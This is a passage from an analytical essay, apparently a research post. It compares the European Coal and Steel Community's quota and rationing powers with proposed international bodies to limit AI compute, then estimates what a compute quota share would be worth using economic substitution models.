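In 1980 an American complaint about cheap European steel cut exports to the United States, and carmakers were using less steel per vehicle. A new price war broke out, and this time the Council agreed to declare a manifest crisis. Alter and Steinberg date the Council's vote to 1981, but the Thyssen case showed that quotas already applied in the last quarter of 1980. The quotas covered about 80 percent of steel products.

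The calculation started from a firm's past output, its reference production, and took off a percentage that the Commission set for each period:

$$\text{quota} = \text{reference production} \times (1 - \text{cut})$$

A firm with a reference production of 500,000 tonnes for the quarter and a 20 percent cut could produce 400,000 tonnes, or 412,000 with the 3 percent tolerance that applied in the first months. The standard fine for ordinary steel was 75 ECU for each tonne above that limit. Firms went to court over mistakes in their quotas, which products the Commission had exempted, and the size of the fines.

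Many producers wanted quotas, because less steel on the market meant higher prices. That made the system easier to introduce, but each firm still had a reason to cheat. Suppose ten equal steelmakers can each produce 1 million tonnes at a cost of 200 ECU a tonne. If they all produce that much, the price is 220 ECU and each earns 20 million ECU. If quotas hold each firm to 800,000 tonnes, the price rises to 300 and each earns 80 million. If one firm then goes back to 1 million tonnes while the others comply, the price falls only to 292 and that firm earns 92 million.

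Ignoring the tolerance, the standard fine on the extra 200,000 tonnes would be 15 million ECU. The firm gained only 12 million, so it would do better to comply. A mill too small to affect the price would make 100 ECU on each extra tonne and pay a fine of 75, so it would still profit from exceeding its quota. The same fine could therefore deter a large firm but not a small one. This may help explain why the small mills around Brescia were so hard to control, although they also had low costs and saw little reason to shrink for the sake of weaker rivals.

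Steelmakers therefore probably complied better than firms would with a limit that brought them no benefit. Most steelmakers gained from a system that also bound their competitors, and the Commission had to deal with those that wanted the higher price without cutting output. Developers under a compute quota would be in a similar position only if they valued their rivals' restraint more than the compute they gave up.

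Even so, cheating remained common after the quotas became compulsory. Alter and Steinberg cite the economist Kent Jones, who concluded that it stopped only when higher input costs brought the price firms wanted to charge into line with the official one. Governments also undermined the plan. While the Community was writing rules to limit subsidies, France nationalised its steel industry to save it and Italy poured money into its state-owned mills.

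### What the quotas bought

Quotas alone could not achieve the permanent plant closures that the Commission wanted. Because a quota depended on past output, it could even help a weak mill survive by reserving it a share of the market. The pressure to close came mainly from the Commission's conditions on subsidies, which let governments support their steelmakers only if the firms reduced capacity. West Germany, the only government to oppose compulsory quotas, dropped its objection in return for rules to phase out the subsidies that kept old plants open, which linked quotas to closures indirectly.

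European producers shut down many of their large integrated works in the 1980s, and the Community helped pay for aid to former steelworkers. By June 1988, 108,285 former British steelworkers had registered for aid under one scheme, and the Community had refunded the British government about 158 million pounds, according to Hansard (1988). That is roughly 1,460 pounds per person registered. But the effect of Community policy is hard to separate from that of falling demand, which would have closed many of these plants anyway.

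Alter and Steinberg offer four reasons why governments accepted in 1980 what they had rejected in 1959. The governments now agreed that demand would not recover and that capacity had to shrink. Their national rescue plans had been expensive and had not worked, and they could blame officials in Brussels for the job losses. Disputes with the United States over cheap exports also gave them a reason to negotiate together. Finally, the treaty would expire in 2002, so any power they gave the Commission would be temporary. This last reason is the least convincing, since 2002 was more than twenty years away and the Council could end the quotas much sooner.

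When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission for help. The governments refused. Free-market ideas had become more influential, and most governments were tired of spending money on the steel industry. After nearly eight years of quotas, they still did not want to make the arrangement permanent.

### Historians' verdicts

The political scientist Ernst Haas gave the most favourable early account. In 1958 he pointed to growing trade in steel between the members, the High Authority's influence, and the firms and unions that were starting to organise across borders. He concluded that "political integration is taking place" and expected it to spread to other industries, but the ministers rejected the High Authority's coal plan the following year.

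Haas and Diebold sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same events. When the High Authority let firms deviate from their published prices, Haas concluded that it could adapt, while Diebold concluded that it could not enforce its rules. The Court struck down the concession, which makes Diebold's reading more persuasive, because the High Authority had failed both to enforce the strict rule and to keep the looser one in place.

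Later historians put more weight on national interests. Alan Milward traced the Community to a bargain among governments. France wanted to prevent West Germany from regaining sole control of its heavy industry, and Italy and Belgium got time to protect their own producers. John Gillingham wrote in 1991 that "the economic impact of the community was slight" and that national governments had kept control over economic policy. But he also credited the Schuman Plan with ending the rivalry over heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise Europe. On his account, the Community mattered a great deal for Franco-German relations even though the High Authority had little power over either country.

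Alter and Steinberg call the Community "mainly a paper tiger". They argue that governments used its powers when enough of them wanted a common policy and otherwise ignored those powers. This fits the record up to 1980 very well, but their evidence on the quota years is less conclusive. They doubt that declaring a manifest crisis changed much, since cheating and subsidies continued. However, firms went to court over their quotas, which they would not have done if the quotas made no difference to them. The Commission also had inspectors in the steelworks and imposed some very large fines. In those years it had considerable power over firms, but much less over the governments that owned or subsidised them.

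Counting how often an institution uses its power can understate that power. The High Authority never had to ration coking coal in 1953, and the German government took account of its views on prices before the Authority had overruled anyone. A list of sanctions would include neither episode. Both concessions were small, though, and the German government gave up little.

### The record on the three tests

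These ratings are rough, and they compare the episodes with one another rather than with other international bodies.

| Episode | Worth of what it could withhold | Discretion | Target's outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coking coal, 1953 | High but falling | Considerable, if it had rationed | American coal |
| Loans, from 1954 | Modest | High | Banks and state loans |
| Coal quotas, 1959 | Low during a surplus | None without the Council | National tariffs and subsidies |
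| Steel quotas, 1980–1988 | High for firms | Low, because of fixed cuts | Poor for firms, good for governments |

Coal lost much of its value as a means of pressure within a few years. A steelworks still needed coking coal, but it could buy American coal, and many other users could switch to oil. Both changes raise the elasticity of substitution in the formula for the loss from a cut-off. By 1959 the High Authority could hardly threaten anyone by withholding coal, because the mines could not sell what they had. It was trying instead to control the right to produce, which is worth something in a glut only if limits on everyone raise the price. The steel quotas raised the price in this way, so permission to produce another tonne was worth about the difference between the supported price and the cost of making it, or 100 ECU in the example above.

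The High Authority had the most discretion over loans, but it had little to offer there. The steel quotas were worth far more to firms, but the fixed cuts left the Commission little room to give one steelmaker a larger quota in return for a favour. None of these episodes produced a concession on anything beyond coal, steel and the trade in them.

Governments could resist these powers much more easily than firms could. A steelmaker in the 1980s could not move its blast furnaces out of the Community, and its own state had to collect any fine. Governments could vote against a plan, subsidise their producers or, like Belgium in 1959, threaten to close their markets. Three governments rejected the coal plan, including the only two whose support could have rescued it.

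## What would an international compute body decide?

No international body exists to limit compute, and proposals for one differ on what it would do. Some would have it enforce a single cap on training compute. Others would have it control most of the world's advanced chips and allocate their use, much as the High Authority could allocate coal in a shortage. The body would have more leverage the more freely it could treat states or firms differently, and even the simplest proposals give it some freedom to do so.

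### A ceiling on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has published a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would not. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

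Member states would have to keep every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. At half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, they would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so a small undeclared cluster would be little use for a banned training run. Each state would register its larger clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. It would normally have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving AI chips.

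An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work, and either council member could veto its decisions. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could change the ceilings at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Suppose the Director-General lowered the ban threshold to $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP after a research breakthrough. A developer planning a run of $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would have to wait. A month later, either the United States or China could restore the old threshold by withholding its approval. The Director-General could thus act before getting approval, whereas the High Authority needed the ministers' agreement before imposing quotas.

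The draft allows much more discretion over runs between the two thresholds. Each run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse or demand changes. A French laboratory planning a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP would need consent from officials of two foreign governments. These inspectors would represent their governments, unlike members of the High Authority, who could not take instructions from any government.

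The technical body could also make exceptions, even above the ban's threshold, for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considered safe. Each exception makes a uniform cap more like a quota. This matters more when the ceiling is low, because more developers will want exceptions.

The proposed ceilings vary enormously. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Koopmanschap also co-wrote one of those four, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The other three are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the draft treaty.

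| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Clusters banned above (FLOP per second) | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ | None given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ | None given | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{17}$ FLOP per second |
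| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{18}$ FLOP per second |

The survey counts $10^{25}$ as a ban in the second row, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, would have been illegal under the strictest proposal but would not have needed a training licence under the two loosest.

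Limits on computing speed can matter more than limits on the size of training runs. A cluster running at $10^{19}$ FLOP per second, about the rated speed of 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP. Under *A Narrow Path*, developers would therefore reach the speed limit long before the ban on large runs affected them. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a cluster at that speed could reach the same total in under four months.

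Whoever sets a ceiling will probably have to keep revising it. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a body that wanted to hold ability constant would have to lower a ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP to

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^5} \approx 4 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP,}$$

which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would even begin monitoring. They would also restrict AI research, partly to slow this decline. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular reviews by experts, who could lower the ceiling when a new model matched the previous best with less compute. That is nearly a formula, though the experts would still choose the tests.

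### Limits on data centres and on speed

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, proposes a cruder limit in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on his blog, Continuations. The United States and China would cap the gigawatts of new data centres they build. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, because satellites can see data centres of that size and the heat they give off.

A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million H100s, if one scales up the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use for a 10-megawatt site. If the next generation of chips did twice as much work per watt, the same gigawatt would provide twice as much compute, and the cap would loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. The cap would also restrict both inference and training. Wenger suggests that other countries could be allowed to build more to serve their own populations. Somebody would have to decide how much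 more, and those countries would then have individual quotas.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants to limit how fast AI improves. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes an essay in which he ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still.

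Amodei compares a speed limit on AI progress to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. Inspectors can count missiles, but there is no agreed unit of AI progress. A laboratory could be over the limit by one reasonable measure and under it by another. A body that applied the same limit to everyone could still have considerable discretion, because it would choose the measure and interpret the results.

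In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, outlined what this might involve. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer.

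In a serious shortage, ministers would have made a similar choice between uses of coal. But under the IFP plan, companies would keep their compute and respond to incentives instead of delivery orders. Nearly all of the plan's 23 recommendations concern American policy. Internationally, it calls for shared guidelines and ways of checking compliance, but no international allocator. One of its criteria for a good policy is avoiding a regulator that is likely to be misused.

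*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a more ambitious scheme called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under a joint regime, they would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited "whitesites", according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s until models were as able as human geniuses. The governments would then pause development so that researchers could work on making AI safe. Later, they would deploy millions of these models.

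Plan A would also change who has advanced AI. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes it as a bargain that lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. A pause at a common level does this without individual quotas, because the leaders stop while the others keep going. Someone still has to judge when the leaders have reached that level and when they may start again. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked what would stop whoever controls the pace from creating artificial scarcity for their own gain.

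The plan's fallback for consumer chips would leave an authority with less to decide. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might introduce cap-and-trade, redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, or do both. Under cap-and-trade, an authority sets the total and holders buy and sell permits. A firm the authority disliked could buy from another holder, unless the authority could block the sale. The High Authority's last coal plan in 1959 would have given mines some of the same freedom by letting them pool their limits.

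### Access for those who meet the conditions

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state only if an International AI Agency had found that the state met its safeguards. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for nuclear material. The agreement would cover roughly one in 400,000 of all computer chips and would need the active support of only five governments: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

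The agency would decide whether a state qualified, but not how many chips a qualifying state could buy. Its discretion would depend on the safeguards. An inspector can easily check whether a country keeps a register of its chips. It is much more a matter of opinion whether the country regulates AI companies well enough, so the agency could be lenient with one state and strict with another.

A refusal would take effect gradually, because the state would keep the chips it already had. It would fall behind as they became outdated, which can happen within a few years. But members could also require chips that stop working or slow down unless they regularly receive a new digital certificate. Whoever issued the certificates could then stop or slow chips already running in another country.

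Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an international forum led by the United States that would certify countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the forum would use access to leading AI models and to markets as leverage. It would withhold finished products, so a country with plenty of chips but no certificate could still train its own models. For a country with neither chips nor models of its own, being refused a certificate could be as serious as a chip embargo.

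### Quotas for producers and users

The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues comes closest to the High Authority's emergency powers. Countries would agree on production quotas for advanced AI chips and divide them among their own manufacturers. They draw on OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate need. Governments could adjust the chip quotas as risks, demand, stockpiles or international tensions changed.

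Buyers would face quotas too. An international council would write the rules and classify buyers, and national export agencies would decide on each application. For example, the council might classify an Indian cloud company, and an official in Washington or Taipei might then decide how many chips it received.

A licence could also limit how much computing a chip does after its sale. The chip would stop, or slow down sharply, once it had performed a set number of FLOP. An H100 running constantly at its rated speed performs about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in 30 days. If the licence allowed that much, the owner would need a new one every month. The authority could renew licences automatically in normal times and refuse when it saw a high risk, or when an owner had moved the chip to a prohibited country. A simple version might be ready within a year, though owners could tamper with it or forge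 licences.

Frequent license renewals would give the authority many more chances to ask for something. A steelmaker in the 1980s received a new quota each quarter, but the Commission could not remotely turn off the furnaces it already had. A licensed chip would run only while the authority kept renewing its license, even though the owner had already paid for it.

### A body that controls the chips

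The most far-reaching proposal, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), would concentrate most of the compute for advanced AI, including training and inference, in a few closely watched facilities. AI research above a certain size could take place only there. The size limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient, so more research would come under the organisation's control.

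The proposal explicitly borrows from the European Coal and Steel Community. A strong executive like the High Authority would make decisions quickly, at least at first. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms and could restrain them in some matters, and a parliament could dismiss them. The IOCCR would control the chips and operate the most advanced AI systems itself, whereas the High Authority gave orders to firms that owned the mines and furnaces.

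Its voting rules would make some sanctions harder to impose than others:

- For a minor violation, the IOCCR could restrict a member's access to the most advanced models. This would need the smallest share of votes.
- For a more serious one, it could cut off access to all advanced models, with a larger share.
- In the gravest cases, it could reduce the member's compute in general, which would need broad agreement.
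- A large enough minority of members could impose a pause on AI development, even if the organisation opposed it.
- A minority of members could also switch off compute remotely to stop dangerous activity. The proposal suggests around 30 percent, though it allows for a higher threshold, possibly above half.

As a last resort, a single state could attack a data centre it considered extremely dangerous. Data centres would be in remote places to limit harm to people nearby.

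Under the IOCCR's rules a minority of members could impose restrictions, whereas in the Community a minority could prevent them, since France and West Germany could together block production quotas. If the IOCCR had six members and a threshold of 30 percent, two would be enough to switch off the chips. A group without enough votes to reduce a member's compute might still have enough to shut it down completely, if it could describe the member's activity as dangerous.

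The IOCCR would eventually allocate compute through a "dynamic quota system" that reflected population and need more than existing strength in AI. As conditions stabilized, states would regain control of more of the inference compute, which they could use to run IOCCR models for approved purposes. The proposal contains no formula for weighing population against need, and small changes in the weights could shift a lot of compute.

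| State | Present capacity | Population (millions) | Share by present capacity | Share by population | Equal weight to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 55.6 | 12.5 | 34.0 |
| B | 30 | 1,400 | 16.7 | 58.3 | 37.5 |
| C | 5 | 100 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

State A would get more than four times as much under one rule as under another. State B's share by population is almost twice what it could use with its own chips, but it could use the full share because the IOCCR would supply the computing time along with the permission. The High Authority would have had similar freedom in a coal shortage.

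### The High Authority's powers and their counterparts

The table sets each of the High Authority's main powers beside the nearest equivalent in the compute proposals.

| High Authority's power | Nearest compute counterpart | Main difference or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Production quotas (Article 58) | Limits on chip production in Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues; ceilings on training | The reason is danger, not a slump |
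| Sharing out supplies (Article 59) | IOCCR quotas; buyers' quotas in Al Ramiah and colleagues | The body creates the shortage |
| Maximum and minimum prices (Article 61) | No close counterpart | Prices would be left to the market |
| Shutting out buyers who broke pricing rules | Refusing chips to uncertified states in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Could apply to a whole country |
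| Ban on outside finance for some projects (Article 54) | Wenger's cap on new data centres | Limits what anyone builds, however they pay for it |
| Loans to firms | No close counterpart | The body has no money to offer |
| Information and inspections (Article 47) | Chip registers and on-site inspectors in Scher and colleagues | Some work needs approval in advance |
| Levy on production (Articles 49 and 50) | Contributions from Executive Council members in Scher and colleagues | No independent income |
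| Limits on exports to non-members | Presumed refusal of chip sales to non-members in Scher and colleagues | Normal policy, not an emergency measure |
| Fines on firms | National fines in Al Ramiah and colleagues | No international fine that states must collect |

Compute bodies would have the most power where the High Authority was cautious. The High Authority had inspectors and could demand figures, but steelmakers did not need two foreign officials to approve each batch of steel. It was also supposed to intervene as little as possible, whereas most of these schemes would restrict compute continuously until someone changed the rules.

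Hardly anyone proposes price control for compute. If a body cuts the supply of chips without controlling prices, chip prices will rise, and manufacturers with a production quota will keep the extra money. A cap on training would instead make permission to train scarce while chips remained plentiful. Unless the body auctioned quotas or charged a fee, a firm with a large quota would get something valuable for free, and the body would decide which firms received that benefit each time it allocated quotas.

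Without a levy like the High Authority's, the body would be weaker against its strongest members. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council would adopt the budget and decide how much each Council member paid. The Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and each could hold up the money for inspectors whose findings it disliked.

### Creating a shortage on purpose

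A compute quota resembles a production quota under Article 58 in form, because it sets a maximum that firms may not exceed. For the firms that receive it, however, it would be more like rationing under Article 59. Many steelmakers welcomed their quotas in the 1980s, when they had too few customers. An AI developer that wants 100 units of compute but may use only 50 is more like a steelworks that cannot get enough coking coal.

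The Treaty of Paris kept the power to restrict production in a glut separate from the power to share out supply in a shortage. A compute body would use both together. It would restrict compute even though people want more of it, which would create a shortage, and then share out what it still allowed.

A compute body could relieve a shortage caused by its own quotas. In a coal shortage, the High Authority could not have produced another million tonnes by raising an allocation, so more coal for Italy would have meant less for others. If state A already has idle chips, a compute body could raise its quota from 50 units to 60 without taking anything from B. It would always have something to offer A, but the offer would raise the total compute allowed, along with whatever danger that brought. If the body refused to raise the total for safety reasons, it would face the same constraint as the High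 Authority, and A's extra ten units would have to come from B or C.

A coal shortage would also have ended when supplies recovered, which anyone could have seen in the figures for stocks and imports. With a compute quota, somebody has to decide when it is safe to end it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a record, over several years, of solving the problems of making AI reliably follow human aims. Experts could disagree for a long time about whether AI research had met that condition.

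The comparison with Article 59 is weaker for a limit on training alone. A steelworks without coking coal had to stop, but a data centre barred from training new models can still run existing ones. Limits on chip production would work like rationing for buyers and like the steel quotas for manufacturers. Chipmakers might earn more by selling fewer chips at a higher price, so some could come to like the system.

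Form and effect also imply different voting rules. If members disagreed, a treaty modelled on Article 58 would leave compute unlimited, while one modelled on Article 59 would let the body set everyone's share.

The draft by Scher and colleagues follows neither model. If the United States and China disagreed, the existing ceilings would stay in force, apart from the Director-General's thirty-day changes. Either country could stop the other from raising or lowering a ceiling, so much would depend on the ceilings set in the original treaty. The technical body could do little to exploit a disagreement over the ceiling, whereas the High Authority could have used its fallback power to influence the ministers' bargain over coal.

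The body's discretion therefore depends more on how a treaty assigns and renews quotas than on whether it mentions them. The body would have little to bargain with if the treaty set quotas by formula, made licences long and allowed trading, even if every state had a different quota. Deciding exceptions case by case and renewing licences every month would give it much more, even under a uniform cap.

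Court review would matter too, as it did for the High Authority. The draft treaty provides for settling disputes between member states, but a laboratory that could not get approval would also need a way to challenge the decision. Judges would find such a case hard to decide. In a coal shortage, they could have compared a state's allocation with its consumption and exports. But if an official refuses a training run because it "could be dangerous", nobody outside the body may be able to check that reason, even if it is sincere.

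## How much would a share of the compute quota be worth, compared with coal or steel?

Coal supplied roughly three quarters of the energy that the six Community states used in the early 1950s. A state that lost much of its coal would have run short of heat, trains, electricity and steel in the same winter. Today's economy depends far less on AI compute, which attracts enormous investment even though most firms still use little or none of it. A share of a compute quota could still be valuable, because the value of a rationed input depends on how much people would lose without it, and spending on the input is a poor guide to that loss.

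### The size of the industries

In 1952 the six states mined about 240 million tonnes of coal and made about 42 million tonnes of steel. At around 13 dollars a tonne for coal and 100 for steel, this output was worth some 7.3 billion dollars, or about 7 percent of a combined GDP of roughly 100 billion. This rough estimate is a little too high because it double-counts the coal that steelworks burned. The two industries employed around 1.5 million people, perhaps one worker in fifty.

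The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 840 billion dollars a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says in *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) that the boom could require investment of 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032.

The percentage for coal and steel measures the value of goods that other industries used up within about a year, while the one for data centres measures spending on equipment that will run for several years. The data centre figure is therefore closer to the cost of sinking a mine than to the value of the coal.

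So far the construction has raised American GDP surprisingly little. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the extra investment, and found that it had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which do not add to US output. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the effect is about 0.6 percent. If the construction stopped and the share gains vanished, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The model predicts "nothing resembling a recession", but Furman leaves open whether that is right.

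That is a fair first estimate of what the United States would lose immediately by obeying a ban on new data centres. It doesn't measure what the country would lose by running short of compute, because Furman left out any productivity gain from using the chips. He believes there is some gain already, but calls the signs of it debatable and not large.

Compute matters far more to an AI company than to the economy as a whole. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2026 and spent 8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter alone it spent nearly 10 billion, according to *Leading AI companies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Yet twice the company's half-year revenue is only about 0.1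 percent of US GDP. A quota with little effect on the American economy could therefore decide whether such a company survives.

### Why a small cost share can mislead

Suppose a country spends 5 percent of its costs on an input and loses 30 percent of that input. A quick estimate of the damage is 5 percent of 30 percent, or 1.5 percent of output. The reasoning comes from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. His theorem concerns changes in productivity in an efficient, competitive economy, but the same logic applies to a small cut in an input:

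$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx s \times \frac{\Delta x}{x}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $x$ is the amount of the input and $s$ is its share of costs. The rule works because firms keep buying an input until one more unit adds only as much value as it costs. The price therefore measures what they would lose with one unit less.

What firms pay for an input does not show how much they would lose if they had a third less of it. A steelworks that is short of coal first turns down the heating in its offices. Later it has to let a furnace cool, and by then a tonne of coal is worth far more than the firm used to pay for it. How soon that happens depends on how easily the firm can replace the input with others, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$.

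An illustrative example shows how much this matters. Let compute make up 5 percent of costs, which is probably well above its present share in the United States, and let a quota cut it by 30 percent while everything else stays the same. Economists often describe such a case with this formula:

$$Y = \left[s\,x^{r} + (1-s)\right]^{1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Output and compute both start at 1, and the quota reduces compute, $x$, to 0.7. If $\sigma$ is 2, then $r$ is 0.5 and $0.7^{0.5}$ is about 0.837. The bracket comes to $0.05 \times 0.837 + 0.95 = 0.992$. Squaring it gives 0.984, so output falls by 1.6 percent. The formula is undefined when $\sigma$ is 1, but it approaches $Y = x^{s}$ as $\sigma$ approaches 1.

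| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output | Value of the last unit, compared with before the cut | Compute's share of output at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.2 times | 4% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.4 times | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 2.0 times | 7% |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 14.8 times | 57% |

The third column is $(Y/x)^{1/\sigma}$. Hulten's rule is close in the first two rows and tolerable in the third, but it fails badly in the last, where compute is almost irreplaceable. If $\sigma$ were zero, output would fall by the full 30 percent.

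The last column shows why an input's cost share is a poor guide to its importance once supply is cut. With an elasticity of 0.1, compute takes 5 percent of spending while it is plentiful, but its share rises elevenfold, to more than half of the economy's output, when it becomes scarce.

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out in 2019 how to extend Hulten's theorem to larger shocks. For the formula above, the first correction is an extra term:

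$$\ln Y \approx s\ln x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s(1-s)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)(\ln x)^2$$

The extra term is negative when $\sigma$ is below 1, so it makes the loss bigger. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for such effects almost tripled the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s. For a very large cut, the predicted loss is still too low even with this term. In the last row of the table, the term raises the prediction from 1.8 to 4.4 percent, about half the true figure.

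Germany came close to testing these ideas in 2022, when it faced the loss of Russian gas. In *What if?*, published that March, Rüdiger Bachmann, Baqaee and seven colleagues estimated that ending Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP. Gas made up only about 1 percent of German spending. For a 30 percent cut in gas, Hulten's rule would give a loss of 0.3 percent, while the formula with an elasticity of 0.1 gives 2.3 percent. Industrialists warned of much larger losses, and the economist Tom Krebs put the loss of production at 3 to 8 percent of GDP. The disagreement was mainly about how much gas firms could replace in the first few months.

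Russia reduced its deliveries over the summer and closed the main pipeline at the end of August. Germans used roughly a fifth less gas than usual, and the economy stagnated but did not collapse. Some firms switched fuels, and others imported products such as ammonia that take a lot of gas to make. The outcome supports the lower estimates, though Germany also had a mild winter, new gas suppliers and several months to prepare. A sudden cutoff in March might have done more harm.

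A compute quota would probably give its targets more warning than Germany had, because states would have to negotiate it first. Which row of the table fits compute depends on how far it can be replaced by better algorithms, smaller models and human labour.

### What the body would have to offer

The third column of the table gives the shadow price, which is what one more unit of a rationed input would be worth to whoever lacks it. The shadow price limits what a compute body could demand in exchange for extra compute, because a state has no reason to give up something it values more than that compute.

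Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and uses 100 units of compute, which cost $0.5 billion each, until a quota cuts it to 70 units. The value of one more unit then depends on how easily other inputs can replace compute. It is about $0.6 billion if the elasticity of substitution is 2, and $7.4 billion if it is 0.1. The state would still have to pay $0.5 billion for the unit, so permission to use it is worth about $0.1 billion with the higher elasticity and $6.9 billion with the lower. Permission to make another tonne of steel in the 1980s had the same kind of value.

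A share of the quota is worth more to a state if the limit has left its own chips idle, because the state has already bought them and needs to pay only for electricity and upkeep.

The value falls quickly as the body relaxes the quota:

| Quota raised | Gain if elasticity is 2 (billion dollars) | Gain if elasticity is 0.1 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| From 70 to 80 units | 5.7 | 53 |
| From 80 to 90 units | 5.4 | 22 |
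| From 90 to 100 units | 5.1 | 8 |

When compute is hard to replace, the first ten of thirty units are worth more than the other twenty together. A body that wanted favours in return for quota would therefore do best to keep the quota tight and release it in small amounts. That incentive could conflict with its job, which is to restrict compute only as far as safety requires.

Permission to use compute is worth little to a state that has no chips. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A bigger quota would help most other countries only if the body also supplied computing time, as the IOCCR would, or if they could sell the unused part.

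If members could trade their quotas, a share would be worth its market price to every member, including those without data centres. The body could then offer something of value to any member, but trading would also make it harder to hurt a particular one.

Compute seems to be scarce even without a quota, so a limit on all compute would begin to hurt immediately. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for the text and code that models produce was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Prices for memory chips and other data-centre components have also risen steeply. In 1959, by contrast, a glut of coal made permission to dig more almost worthless.

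*Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) offers some evidence of what users would lose, citing an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that the gains from the best models can be five to ten times what customers pay to use them. Barczentewicz was arguing against limits on European access to American services, and wrote for a think tank that takes money from companies with an interest in the subject. The estimate also describes valuable uses, and a customer's least useful query may be worth barely more than its price. A small cut in compute would remove mostly such queries, and only a deep cut would reach the work worth ten times its price.

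### Limiting training or limiting all compute

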